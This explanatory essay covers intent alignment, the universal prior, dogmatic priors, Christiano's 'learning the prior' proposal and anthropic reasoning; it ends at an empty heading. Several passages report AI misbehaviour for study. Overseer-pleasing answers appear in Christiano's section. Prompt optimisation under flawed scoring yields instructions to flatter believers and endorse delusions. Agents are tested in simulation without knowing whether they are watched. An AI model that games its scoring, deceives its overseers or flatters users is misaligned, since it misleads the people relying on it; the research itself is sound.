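# Priors, anthropic assumptions and the malign-prior argument in intent-aligned AI

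## What does intent alignment leave undecided?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. It still needs beliefs before it can act, and evidence alone can't supply them. It needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it takes the evidence into account. It also needs a way to reason about its own place among the observers who might exist, which philosophers call anthropic reasoning. A user may know exactly what she wants but have no view on which prior or which method of anthropic reasoning the system should use.

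Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave intent alignment its usual definition. He also argued that one much-studied prior would put a lot of weight on hypotheses containing agents with their own goals, and that those agents could use this weight to influence anyone who reasons with the prior. If he is right, an AI could sincerely try to help its user while adversaries that exist only inside a hypothesis steer what it does.

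### An assistant who is trying

In 2018, Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He later called this "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment", and he restated it in nearly the same terms in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) still uses it as the narrow technical sense of alignment.

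The model for it is a human assistant who tries her hardest to do what her employer wants. She may misunderstand an instruction. She may miss a side effect because she doesn't know enough about the world, or see it coming and not realise that her employer would mind. She might even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. None of this makes her less aligned in Christiano's sense, which concerns her motives only. Teaching her more would make her a better assistant without making her a more aligned one. (The analogy gives out for very weak systems. If an assistant can't recognise or communicate with H, there may be no sense in asking whether it is aligned with H.)

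Christiano means the definition *de dicto*, so "what H wants" is read as a description and not as the particular thing H wants. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the other reading, *de re*, A doesn't meet the definition, because it is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want apples. On the *de dicto* reading A is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it has a false belief about what that is.

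A can ask H what to do, but it must first decide whether the question is worth H's time. An aligned assistant would try to make that decision the way H wants, too. The decision depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident A already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. A has to estimate all of these and can do so badly. Christiano counts an assistant that stays silent when it should have asked as mistaken, not misaligned.

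Christiano acknowledged that the definition is imprecise. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet it would be wrong to say that reproduction is what a given person is trying to do, so an AI's training objective is a poor guide to what the AI is trying to do. The phrase "what H wants" is even less precise. Christiano has said that he means an idealised version of H's wants, which is hard to define, rather than whatever H would say at the moment. The definition doesn't settle whether wants in that sense could include a prior.

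### Where beliefs fall

The definition suggests a way of cutting up the problem of building AI that does what people want. One part is motivation: getting the system to try. The other is competence: making it good enough that its trying works. Beliefs go on the competence side, and this holds for beliefs about H as much as for beliefs about the world, as the apples show. (How urgent the problems on that side are is a matter of dispute.)

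Whether a bad prior counts as an alignment failure depends on the definition of alignment, and many people use one other than intent alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals that go by the name "alignment". Under the one it calls Task Reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible. Every false belief that affects an output is then an alignment failure, and a bad prior would be too. The other two ideals concern the effects of deployed AI on society and the avoidance of AI systems that pursue undesirable outcomes in the world.

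Much practical research also defines alignment by behaviour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice researchers aim for AI that "behaves as intended". An assistant that buys the wrong fruit fails that test, whatever it was trying to do. The claim that alignment leaves the prior open is therefore specifically about intent alignment. Someone who prefers a broader definition can accept everything that follows and say that an AI whose prior is left open is not yet fully aligned.

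The split is used in practice. *ConflictBench* (2026), a benchmark for human–AI conflict, includes a grading prompt for dialogues that end in task failure. The grader uses the AI's actions and written reasoning to decide whether the AI lacked the capability or the right values. If the AI wanted to save the human but was "too limited or confused", the grader records an alignment success.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), draws a similar line between misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without realising. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. But the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly. If training has taught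 a model to believe honestly that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, the paper counts the result as misalignment. Christiano and DeepMind therefore classify some cases of sincere false belief differently.

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle them well. That seems right for the transmission line, since someone can check the line and the operators can correct the agent or give it better data. It is less clear for a prior, because two systems with different priors can give the same answers to every question the testers know how to grade and still disagree on a question they don't know how to grade.

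### One study, two assistants

Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how evidence should change probabilities, has three ingredients. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With H now standing for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds:

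$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose two AI assistants both want to do right by the same user, who eats a food containing a certain additive. A new study reports a result that is four times as likely if the additive is harmful as if it is harmless. Both assistants read the study and agree about the factor of four, but they have different priors. The trusting assistant started at a 1% chance of harm, perhaps because most additives on sale turn out to be fine. The wary assistant started at 40%, perhaps because it gave more weight to a few chemically similar substances that turned out to be harmful.

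| | Trusting assistant | Wary assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability of harm | 1% | 40% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 40 to 60 |
| Odds after the study | 4 to 99 | 160 to 60 |
| Posterior probability of harm | about 4% | about 73% |
| Warns the user at a 20% threshold | no | yes |

The 20% threshold comes from the user, who thinks a missed warning is four times as bad as a false alarm. Both assistants understand this perfectly, but only the wary one warns her. An explicit instruction, such as "tell me if there's a one in five chance that this is harming me", wouldn't change that. Both would follow it exactly, but each would estimate the chance from its own prior.

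If further independent studies of the same strength came in, the trusting assistant would reach about 14% after the second and 39% after the third, at which point it would warn the user too. The usual reassurance about priors is that enough data will swamp them, and this is a good one for questions that keep producing data. But it doesn't help the user in the meantime, because after a single study an assistant warns her only if it started above roughly 6%.

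It is also hard to say which assistant is incompetent, because both did the arithmetic correctly and neither overlooked anything in the study. If the additive proves harmful, the wary assistant will have served her better, but it was no more skilled. The split counts the prior as part of competence, though a prior doesn't improve with skill the way knowledge of power lines does. A more capable system can gather more evidence and compute its consequences faster, but it still has to start from some prior.

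### A prior for an ideal learner

Theorists have a standard proposal for where an ideal learner should start. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and it goes by the name of the universal prior. The hypotheses are computer programs. Write everything the learner has observed as a string of bits, x. Any program that outputs a string beginning with x is a possible account of where the data came from, and a program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gave the total in this form:

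$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and x* means any output that starts with x. The sum includes only minimal programs, so padding a program with bits that the computer never reads doesn't create a new hypothesis. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the computer's input, the chance that the tosses produce one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(-ℓ), and ξ(x) is the chance that the output begins with x.

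The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. A million zeros have a short description because a brief loop prints them all. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that is ten bits shorter, and the shortest programs dominate the sum.

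The learner then rules out every program that doesn't reproduce the data so far. Each program's likelihood is either one or zero, so the survivors keep their original weights relative to one another. Suppose only two programs survive, a 100-bit program that outputs a 1 next and a 103-bit program that outputs a 0. The learner gives odds of eight to one, or about 89%, that the next bit is a 1. Those odds come entirely from the three-bit difference in length, so they are the same even after a billion observations on which the programs agreed.

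People treat this as the model of an ideal learner partly because it combines some old ideas in one formula. Hutter traces it to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that is consistent with the evidence, Occam's preference for simple explanations, and Bayes's rule for updating. The main reason, though, is a set of theorems. For any probability distribution that a computer can calculate, the universal prior gives every string, up to a constant factor, at least 2 to the minus K times the probability that the distribution gives it, where K is the distribution's description length. The penalty can be enormous, but it stays fixed as data accumulate.

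Solomonoff proved from this that if some computable distribution really does generate the data, the learner's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected squared gaps between the two, added up over an endless sequence, come to at most about 0.35 × K. There is a bound on wrong guesses as well. Compare a learner that always guesses the bit it thinks likelier with an expert who knows the true distribution and does the same. If the expert is expected to make E errors, the learner's expected extra errors are at most

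$$h + \sqrt{4Eh + h^2}, \qquad h \approx 0.69\,K$$

If the true distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, the learner will have made at most about 53,000 more errors than the expert, or 5%, by the time the expert has made a million. That percentage keeps shrinking as the expert makes more errors. (Both bounds leave out a constant that depends on U.) The learner needs no information about the source except that it is computable. Hutter concluded that sequence prediction could be viewed as essentially solved, apart from the computation required.

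Ignoring the limits of computation is a large simplification. No computer can exactly calculate the universal prior or AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined by combining the prior with a rule for choosing actions, so neither will be used in a product. Theorists use them to study what unlimited computing power would make possible, and a flaw that remained even then would be a flaw in the ideal.

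The theorems limit the total of the learner's errors but not which predictions the errors fall on. This matters for an AI that has to act, because an error could fall on a trivial bit or on the one that decides whether a user takes a dangerous drug. There is also more than one universal prior, because description lengths depend on the computer U, in effect the programming language, which somebody has to choose. Switching to a different U can lengthen or shorten programs by up to some constant. That constant becomes negligible in the long run but may matter over a short run, since a difference of 20 bits changes a prior probability by a factor of about a million.

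### The two choices

The data for Hutter's learner is just the string it receives. An AI working in the world must also consider that several systems might be receiving the same inputs. Suppose two hypotheses are equally simple and fit everything the AI has seen, but only one system is in its position under the first, while a thousand copies are under the second. The AI has to decide whether the larger number counts in favour of the second hypothesis. The two best-known rules for such cases, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, can give different answers. An AI that is trying to help needs some rule, even if its user has never heard of either.

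Even if an AI has the right motive, its conclusions depend on which prior and which theory of anthropic reasoning it uses. The prior sets how much probability it gives to each account of the world before it looks at the evidence. The anthropic theory determines what it infers from existing as a particular observer in a particular situation.

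## Can users supply the prior?

An AI that is trying to do what its user wants could use her prior, if she had one. She could try to state it, or the AI could try to work out what she would believe if she thought hard enough. The designers could also build in a standard formula, such as the universal prior, in the hope that no one will have to choose a prior. All three approaches have problems. In 2020 Christiano proposed a more promising one, in which people never state a prior and only judge the candidates that a search presents.

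### Asking her

The user from the additive example can probably give a number if the AI asks how likely the additive is to harm her, but the AI needs much more than that. Suppose thirty yes-or-no questions bear on what it should do for her. There are about a billion possible combinations of answers, and a complete prior assigns a probability to each one. For nearly all of them, she has no probability in mind. She could reduce how many she has to give by saying that some of the questions are unrelated, but that is also a belief about the world, and she may have no view on it.

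The probabilities she does give may be inconsistent. Suppose she says there is a 5% chance that the additive will harm her at all and, a week later, an 8% chance that it will damage her liver. Liver damage is a kind of harm, so she can't be right about both. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) mentions an old argument of Bruno de Finetti's that someone who bets at inconsistent odds can be made to lose money whatever happens. At her own odds, she will pay $8 for a ticket that pays $100 if the additive damages her liver, and sell for $5 a ticket that pays $100 if it harms her at all. She is now $3 down and can't win it back. If the additive damages her liver, the two payouts cancel. If it harms her in some other way, she owes $100. If it doesn't harm her, neither ticket pays.

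The AI can point this out, but then she has to decide whether to restore consistency by raising the 5% or lowering the 8%. If she doesn't choose, the AI has to, and that part of the prior no longer comes from her.

Possibilities that have never occurred to her are harder still. Perhaps the additive is harmless in itself but feeds a gut bacterium that nobody has identified. She could sensibly set aside 10% for "something I haven't thought of", but that doesn't help much with Bayes' rule. To update on a new study, the AI needs to know how likely the result would be if something she hasn't thought of were true, and nobody can work that out until someone specifies the possibility.

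### Working it out for her

Perhaps the AI should infer what the user would believe if she had time to think everything through. The questions she asks and the things she buys are evidence about this. But inference from evidence needs a prior, so the AI must already have probabilities for what her considered view might be.

Suppose the AI thinks that she would settle, on reflection, on either a 1% or a 40% chance that the additive is harmful. It notices that she reads the label on everything she buys, which it considers twice as likely if she would settle on 40%. An AI that began with even odds between the two views now favours the 40% view by two to one. Averaging the views with those weights gives it a prior of 27% for harm, and the study that multiplied the odds by four raises this to about 60%. For an AI that began with only a 5% chance that she would settle on 40%, the same evidence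 and method give a prior just under 5%, which the study raises to about 17%. At her 20% threshold, the first AI warns her and the second doesn't, though both were trying to use her prior.

This circularity isn't always serious. If the AI could check its guesses against thousands of her considered judgements, the data would swamp its starting assumptions. The trouble is that it wants to know where she would end up after a process that she has never gone through. Nobody has observed the outcome, so the AI's own assumptions about where reflection leads do most of the work. (Postponing the choice until people and AIs really have reflected is a different proposal, and the AI still needs a prior in the meantime.)

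### A formula nobody chooses

Even the universal prior, which comes from mathematics and not from anyone's opinions, requires somebody to choose its reference machine, the computer U. Neth uses a string of ten zeros to show how much can depend on this choice. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter and takes several more. A prior built on Python therefore makes another zero more likely than a one. In a language where "ten zeros and then ones" is a basic operation and "zeros forever" is awkward to write, the second program is shorter, so a prior built on that language makes a one more likely.

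Suppose the gap is 15 bits in each language and these are the only two programs worth considering. Both learners use a universal prior and have seen the same ten bits, but the Python learner gives odds of about 33,000 to one that the next bit is a zero, while the other gives the same odds that it is a one.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about ordinary language in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. The green hypothesis seems simpler, but a language with "grue" as a basic word would need a longer phrase for "green". Neth accordingly calls reference machines "natural" or "gruesome", and argues that the universal prior gives no reason to prefer the natural ones.

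Defenders of the universal prior reply that these differences disappear as data come in. Any universal machine U can run the programs of another, U′, once it has a compiler, a fixed program of some length k that translates them. With ξ_U for the universal prior built on U, this gives, for every string x,

$$\xi_U(x) \ge 2^{-k}\,\xi_{U'}(x)$$

So the two priors must give zero probability to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such priors converge as they are updated on more of the same data. Under either prior, with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks towards zero.

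The theorem is true, but it puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and with a 1,000-bit compiler one prior can start with 2^1000 times less weight on some hypothesis than the other does. As Neth says, following the philosopher Adam Elga, convergence in the long run doesn't resolve the worry about the short run. After any finite number of green emeralds, the theorem gives no reason to expect the next one to be green.

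### An agent that never finds out

The convergence reply also assumes that the learner only observes. An AI that acts has some control over what data it gets, so it may never collect the data that would correct it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this can make Hutter's AIXI, which takes whatever actions it expects to earn the most reward, fail badly.

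Their main construction starts with an ordinary universal prior ξ and any policy π that a computer can follow, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. It can be a silly one, such as "do nothing". Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter describe as going to hell. They mix the two:

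$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is any small positive number. The mixture still gives some weight to every environment that ξ does, so it counts as a universal prior. With ε at 0.01, about 99% of the agent's belief goes to the hell environment and about 1% to the ordinary prior.

Rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing in the 99% case and at most 1 in the other, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. It therefore follows π whenever π's expected reward is above 0.01. While it does, everything it sees is equally likely under ν and ξ, so its 99% credence never changes, however long it runs. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. In a game that gives a point for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep AIXI following a rule that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. An assistant that was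 similarly sure that any warning leads to disaster would never warn its user, and so would never learn that warnings are safe.

This is consistent with the convergence results for prediction, because AIXI does learn to predict what happens under the policy it follows. It is mistaken only about the actions it never takes. Even a short compiler allows this mistake. With ε at 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run the ordinary machine's programs with just 7 extra bits. A learner that only predicts would soon overcome a 7-bit handicap, but the dogmatic agent may never try the actions that would correct its mistake.

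Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. In the version with two possible actions, the reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as a list of which actions to flip before they reach the environment. All such lists are equally likely, so the environment is as likely to receive one action as the other, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

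Nobody would choose either of these priors by accident, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But ruling them out requires judging which machines are natural, and the formula was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Designers could require short compilers to and from a trusted machine, but then they have to choose that machine.

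More exploration partly solves the problem. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that forces itself to explore, and its average performance approaches the best still available to it whichever reference machine it uses. But it has two traits that would be bad in an assistant. It must sometimes take actions that it thinks are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the performance standard by walking into a trap, because the best performance still available inside the trap is very poor.

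### Exact or usable

The universal prior is uncomputable, and the usual reply is that computers can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply and the convergence reply undermine each other, because approximations of the universal prior need not converge.

The argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, he defined a sequence of bits that starts with 0. Each later bit is the one to which the prior assigns the lower probability, given the bits so far, or 0 if both are equally likely. A computer can produce this sequence because it can calculate the prior. But the prior never gives any bit after the first more than an even chance, so its predictions never come to match the pattern, and it assigns the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

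For a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, Putnam's recipe produces only zeros, and after a billion of them the prior still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being a one. Another computable prior might give endless zeros a probability of 1 from the start, so the two will never agree. Two approximations of the universal prior would be less crude, but each must still fail to learn some sequence in this way, and the sequences can differ. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart on such cases. If one prior gives some probability to an event to which the other gives zero probability, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

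The convergence theorem holds for the exact universal prior, but nothing can run that prior. The designers would have to use an approximation, which lacks the guarantee. Requiring all acceptable approximations to miss the same patterns would restore convergence, but only by assuming in advance that those patterns never occur, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid.

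Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. This counts against a possible reply, that the AI really believes the exact prior and uses the approximation only to calculate. Neth's doubt seems right for an AI, because the designers install the approximation and it's hard to say what else in the system would make the exact prior the AI's own.

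The dilemma removes the guarantee that was the main reason for thinking the choice of machine didn't matter. It doesn't show that two sensible approximations would in fact disagree about food additives. Neth adds that none of this should trouble subjective Bayesians, who always held that a prior expresses somebody's personal beliefs. On their view, the user was the right source of the prior, and the difficulty is eliciting it.

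### Judging instead of stating

Trained neural networks have a version of the same problem. Many networks can fit the same past data but differ on new cases, and the details of training determine which one results. According to *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), training may favour, for example, the network with the smallest weights or the one the training algorithm finds most easily. Christiano thought none of these was anywhere close to what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data.

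Christiano regarded this as a safety problem as well as an inefficiency. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) reconstructs part of his reasoning, which concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A network might answer these truthfully or give whatever answer would look best to its overseers. Training rewards both policies equally on questions people can check, and the second may well be simpler, so a network biased towards simplicity could learn it.

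His remedy needs two sets of questions. D contains questions x with known answers y, perhaps billions of them, far too many for anyone to read. D* contains the new questions that matter. Between them comes a text, z, which sets out background assumptions, models and estimates. The aim is to find the text

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

The first term measures how plausible a person finds z before looking at the data. Each term in the sum measures how likely she finds the answer y to the question x if she takes z as true. Apart from a constant, the total is the logarithm of Bayes' rule, so z* is the text she would find most probable if she could somehow update on all of D. She never has to think about more than one data point at a time. (Christiano wanted z to be able to express uncertainty, for example by saying that a disease's reproduction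 number is somewhere between 2 and 3.)

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, renamed it and set out a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). It runs like this:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and how likely particular answers are given a text. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask them for these probabilities directly, so they compare two candidates and pick the likelier one. Neural networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
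2. A search uses the imitations to look for the text with the highest total. As it reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, so that the imitations stay accurate.
3. People read the winning text and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A final network learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest of D*.

### The husky on the grass

Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but don't know all the breeds. D is a set of labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In D*, some huskies are on grass.

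Two texts fit D equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other identifies a husky by many white pixels in the bottom half of the picture. Training a neural network on D does not particularly favor the first, and if the network learns the second, it will miss the huskies on grass. People find the first far more plausible because they expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog, not the ground.

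Suppose D contains 1,000 photos, and a person following either text gives the correct label a 95% chance each time. The sums over the data are then identical and cancel. If people find the text describing huskies as wolf-like 10,000 times as plausible as the text about white pixels, it wins by exactly that factor. The labellers then see a photo of a husky on grass along with the winning text, and label it a husky.

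The human prior settles the choice here only because the data leave it open. Suppose the pixel text did slightly better and gave each correct label a 96% chance. Over 1,000 photos, treated as independent, that small advantage compounds to about 35,000 to one, and the search picks the pixel text. For someone whose considered odds were 10,000 to one, this is the correct update. But if she would have said a million to one after more thought, the search has picked the wrong text. The procedure still depends on how accurately people can report the strength of their convictions, which was part of the problem with asking the user directly.

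This approach handles the other difficulties better. The user doesn't have to list every hypothesis in advance, because the search can find texts she would never have thought of, and she only has to judge what it finds. But it can't help with texts the search never reaches, and searching through long texts is hard. Christiano suggested having people propose hypotheses, training a model to imitate their proposals, and focusing the search on hypotheses like those the model produces.

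Some circularity remains. ESRogs, commenting on Christiano's post, asked whether this leaves "the same problem at one remove", since the network that imitates people's answers has a strange prior of its own. Christiano replied that neural networks are fine when they can learn from as many random samples as they need of the questions they will face. People use z to generalize from snow to grass, and the network only has to interpolate between answers they have already given about D*.

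Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the network could still misbehave rarely. Suppose it learns from N human answers, then answers ten times as many questions by itself, and has a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. A catastrophic answer then has roughly a 10% chance of appearing during training and a 63% chance of appearing at least once in use. Christiano agreed that sampling guarantees good quality only on average, and that preventing rare failures would take another method. He thought the proposal was still progress, because without it the overseers couldn't even tell which behaviour was good.

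### What people would have to judge

In the husky example, it hardly matters whose judgement the networks imitate, since almost anyone would prefer the wolf-like description. But a trusting user and a wary one would rate the same texts differently in the additive example, so the designers would have to choose which user to imitate or collect enough judgements from each to imitate them separately.

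The bigger difficulty is the size of z. If it is a few pages long, anyone can assess it, but the resulting forecasts will be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D. An AI trained in the ordinary way would forecast better, and few developers would give up that advantage. Christiano therefore imagined a z the size of a library, perhaps trillions of words, which would exist only as the output of another model that produces any part on request. People would have help in using it, for instance through debate, in which two AI systems argue about what z implies and cite short passages to a human judge, or amplification, in which AI assistants help a person answer a large question by breaking it into smaller ones.

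This kind of help seems more likely to let people use z than judge its plausibility. To label one photo, a person needs only the passages on dogs that look like the one in the picture. But the formula also includes the plausibility of z as a whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* identifies this as the harder problem, since z is enormous and a person can take in only a little of it at a time. Even if every page that people read was sensible, the text could still be absurd elsewhere.

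Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes considers a blind person who has to label the photos from written instructions, pixel by pixel, and suggests making z a neural network with notes on what its parts do instead. The person could then run the network and rely on the notes, but the notes have to be right. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits the training photos perfectly, and people would catch the mistake only by inspecting the network's connections and seeing that the "husky" signal fires without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. It's unclear whether anyone could do this for a network large enough to be useful.

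### What became of it

Barnes described imitative generalisation in 2021 as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano had been excited about it, though he warned that it might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons. He later became less optimistic about compressing a vast z into a manageable model, and told a commenter that a z good enough to compete would probably "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the idea, reached a similar view in 2022.

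If they are right, people would have to understand a network's internals well enough to judge how plausible its beliefs are. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then become "microscope AI", Chris Olah's idea that people should study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge themselves instead of running the network. Barnes had already noticed that the two ideas were converging.

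*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, later tested a related idea. On three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, the researchers had one language model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to improve its score, without changing its weights. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with the dubious ideas of users who trusted AI advice. The resulting instructions included explicit directions to contradict sceptics and tell believers that they were right. Across the three tasks, a large majority of the instructions that produced frequent cheating described it. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned their cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the offending passages from the instructions generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the intended task.

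This is some evidence that a search can store what it learns in text that people can read and correct. It doesn't test Christiano's proposal, because the search kept whatever text scored best, and people's sense of what was plausible played no part until they edited the text afterwards. One commenter on the post saw big similarities to imitative generalisation, but didn't know of any empirical work on it. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions performed as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

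Reading the text didn't always reveal what it would do, either. Biddulph and colleagues found that after the editing, a harmless-looking instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. In Christiano's procedure, people apply z themselves, so they should be less exposed to such hidden effects. But the z he had in mind might run to trillions of words, while these instructions would fit on a page or two.

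## Why does an aligned agent need a theory of anthropic reasoning?

Even with a complete prior over ways the world might be, an AI may not know which system in the world it is, because some of those worlds may contain several systems with exactly its memories and inputs. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. People hardly ever face it in practice, but AI systems can. As Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), somebody can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory, or place it in a simulation that closely resembles its usual environment. The AI may know exactly how such simulations work and still not know whether it is in one.

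Safety testing is an ordinary situation in which an aligned agent needs anthropic reasoning. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a tester who runs an agent in simulation, perhaps several times in a row, and deploys it only if it behaves as intended each time. An assistant in that position may want only to help its user, but it doesn't know whether it has a real user or is being tested in simulation.

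### A coin and two awakenings

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then assign to the coin having landed heads?

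Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if someone had drawn her at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen reference class. If the class consists of her awakenings in the experiment, it has one member under heads and two under tails, all with the same evidence. She is therefore certain to have this evidence whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The other half splits evenly between the Monday and Tuesday awakenings under tails.

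Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers in her situation. Tails has two and heads has one, so

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 2} = \tfrac13$$

Both answers are odd in some way. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. Under SSA, her probability for heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake her on Monday either way, and she would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Under SIA, her probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which seems right. But on Sunday she thought heads had a chance of 1/2 and was sure she would wake up, so under SIA she changes her mind about the coin after waking up just as she expected.

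Repeating the experiment doesn't settle whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. In 1,000 runs there will be about 1,500 awakenings, and about 500 of them will follow heads. If she always guesses tails, she is right at about two-thirds of her awakenings but in only about half of the experiments, and nothing in the problem determines which to count. Philosophers and physicists still disagree about the answer. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 while acknowledging that 1/3 is the dominant view, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3.

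### What each rule costs

The best-known objection to SSA is that it leads to the doomsday argument, which is meant to show that people have systematically underestimated the risk of early human extinction. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, identified SSA as the premise behind it. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in all. If you are a random draw from all of them, your chance of being the 60 billionth is 1,000 times higher if the total is 200 billion. You should therefore favor the smaller total by 1,000 to one, even though you have learned nothing about asteroids or pandemics.

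SIA avoids this. Each hypothesis contains exactly one person in the position of the 60 billionth human, so neither gains.

The argument also depends on taking all humans as the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. According to *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021), proposals range from all possible sentient beings to people exactly identical to you. The widest classes penalise any theory on which most observers are unlike you. Lacki argues that applying this penalty thoroughly leads to solipsism, because the theory that does best is the one in which you are the only observer.

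Narrow reference classes also have a problem, which Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) illustrates with two kinds of observer who meet in pairs and share everything they know. If each observer uses only its own kind as the reference class, the two members of a pair can assign different odds to the same theory. Bostrom has compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal replied that a prior at least expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class "reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything".

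SSA is hard to give up because it lets us use measurements as evidence even in a very large universe. In a large enough universe, every possible misleading measurement has been made by some observer, so the fact that somebody obtained a certain reading is no evidence of anything. Bostrom's solution is to treat your reading as a random draw from all the readings that observers make, most of which are accurate.

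The best-known objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In Neal's version, ordinary evidence supports two cosmological theories equally, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA says the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then favours the second by a million to one, he still favours the first by a million to one and concludes the equipment was faulty. Lacki thinks the doomsday argument is presumptuous in the same way, since it also leads to extreme certainty about things nobody has observed.

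### Doing without a reference class

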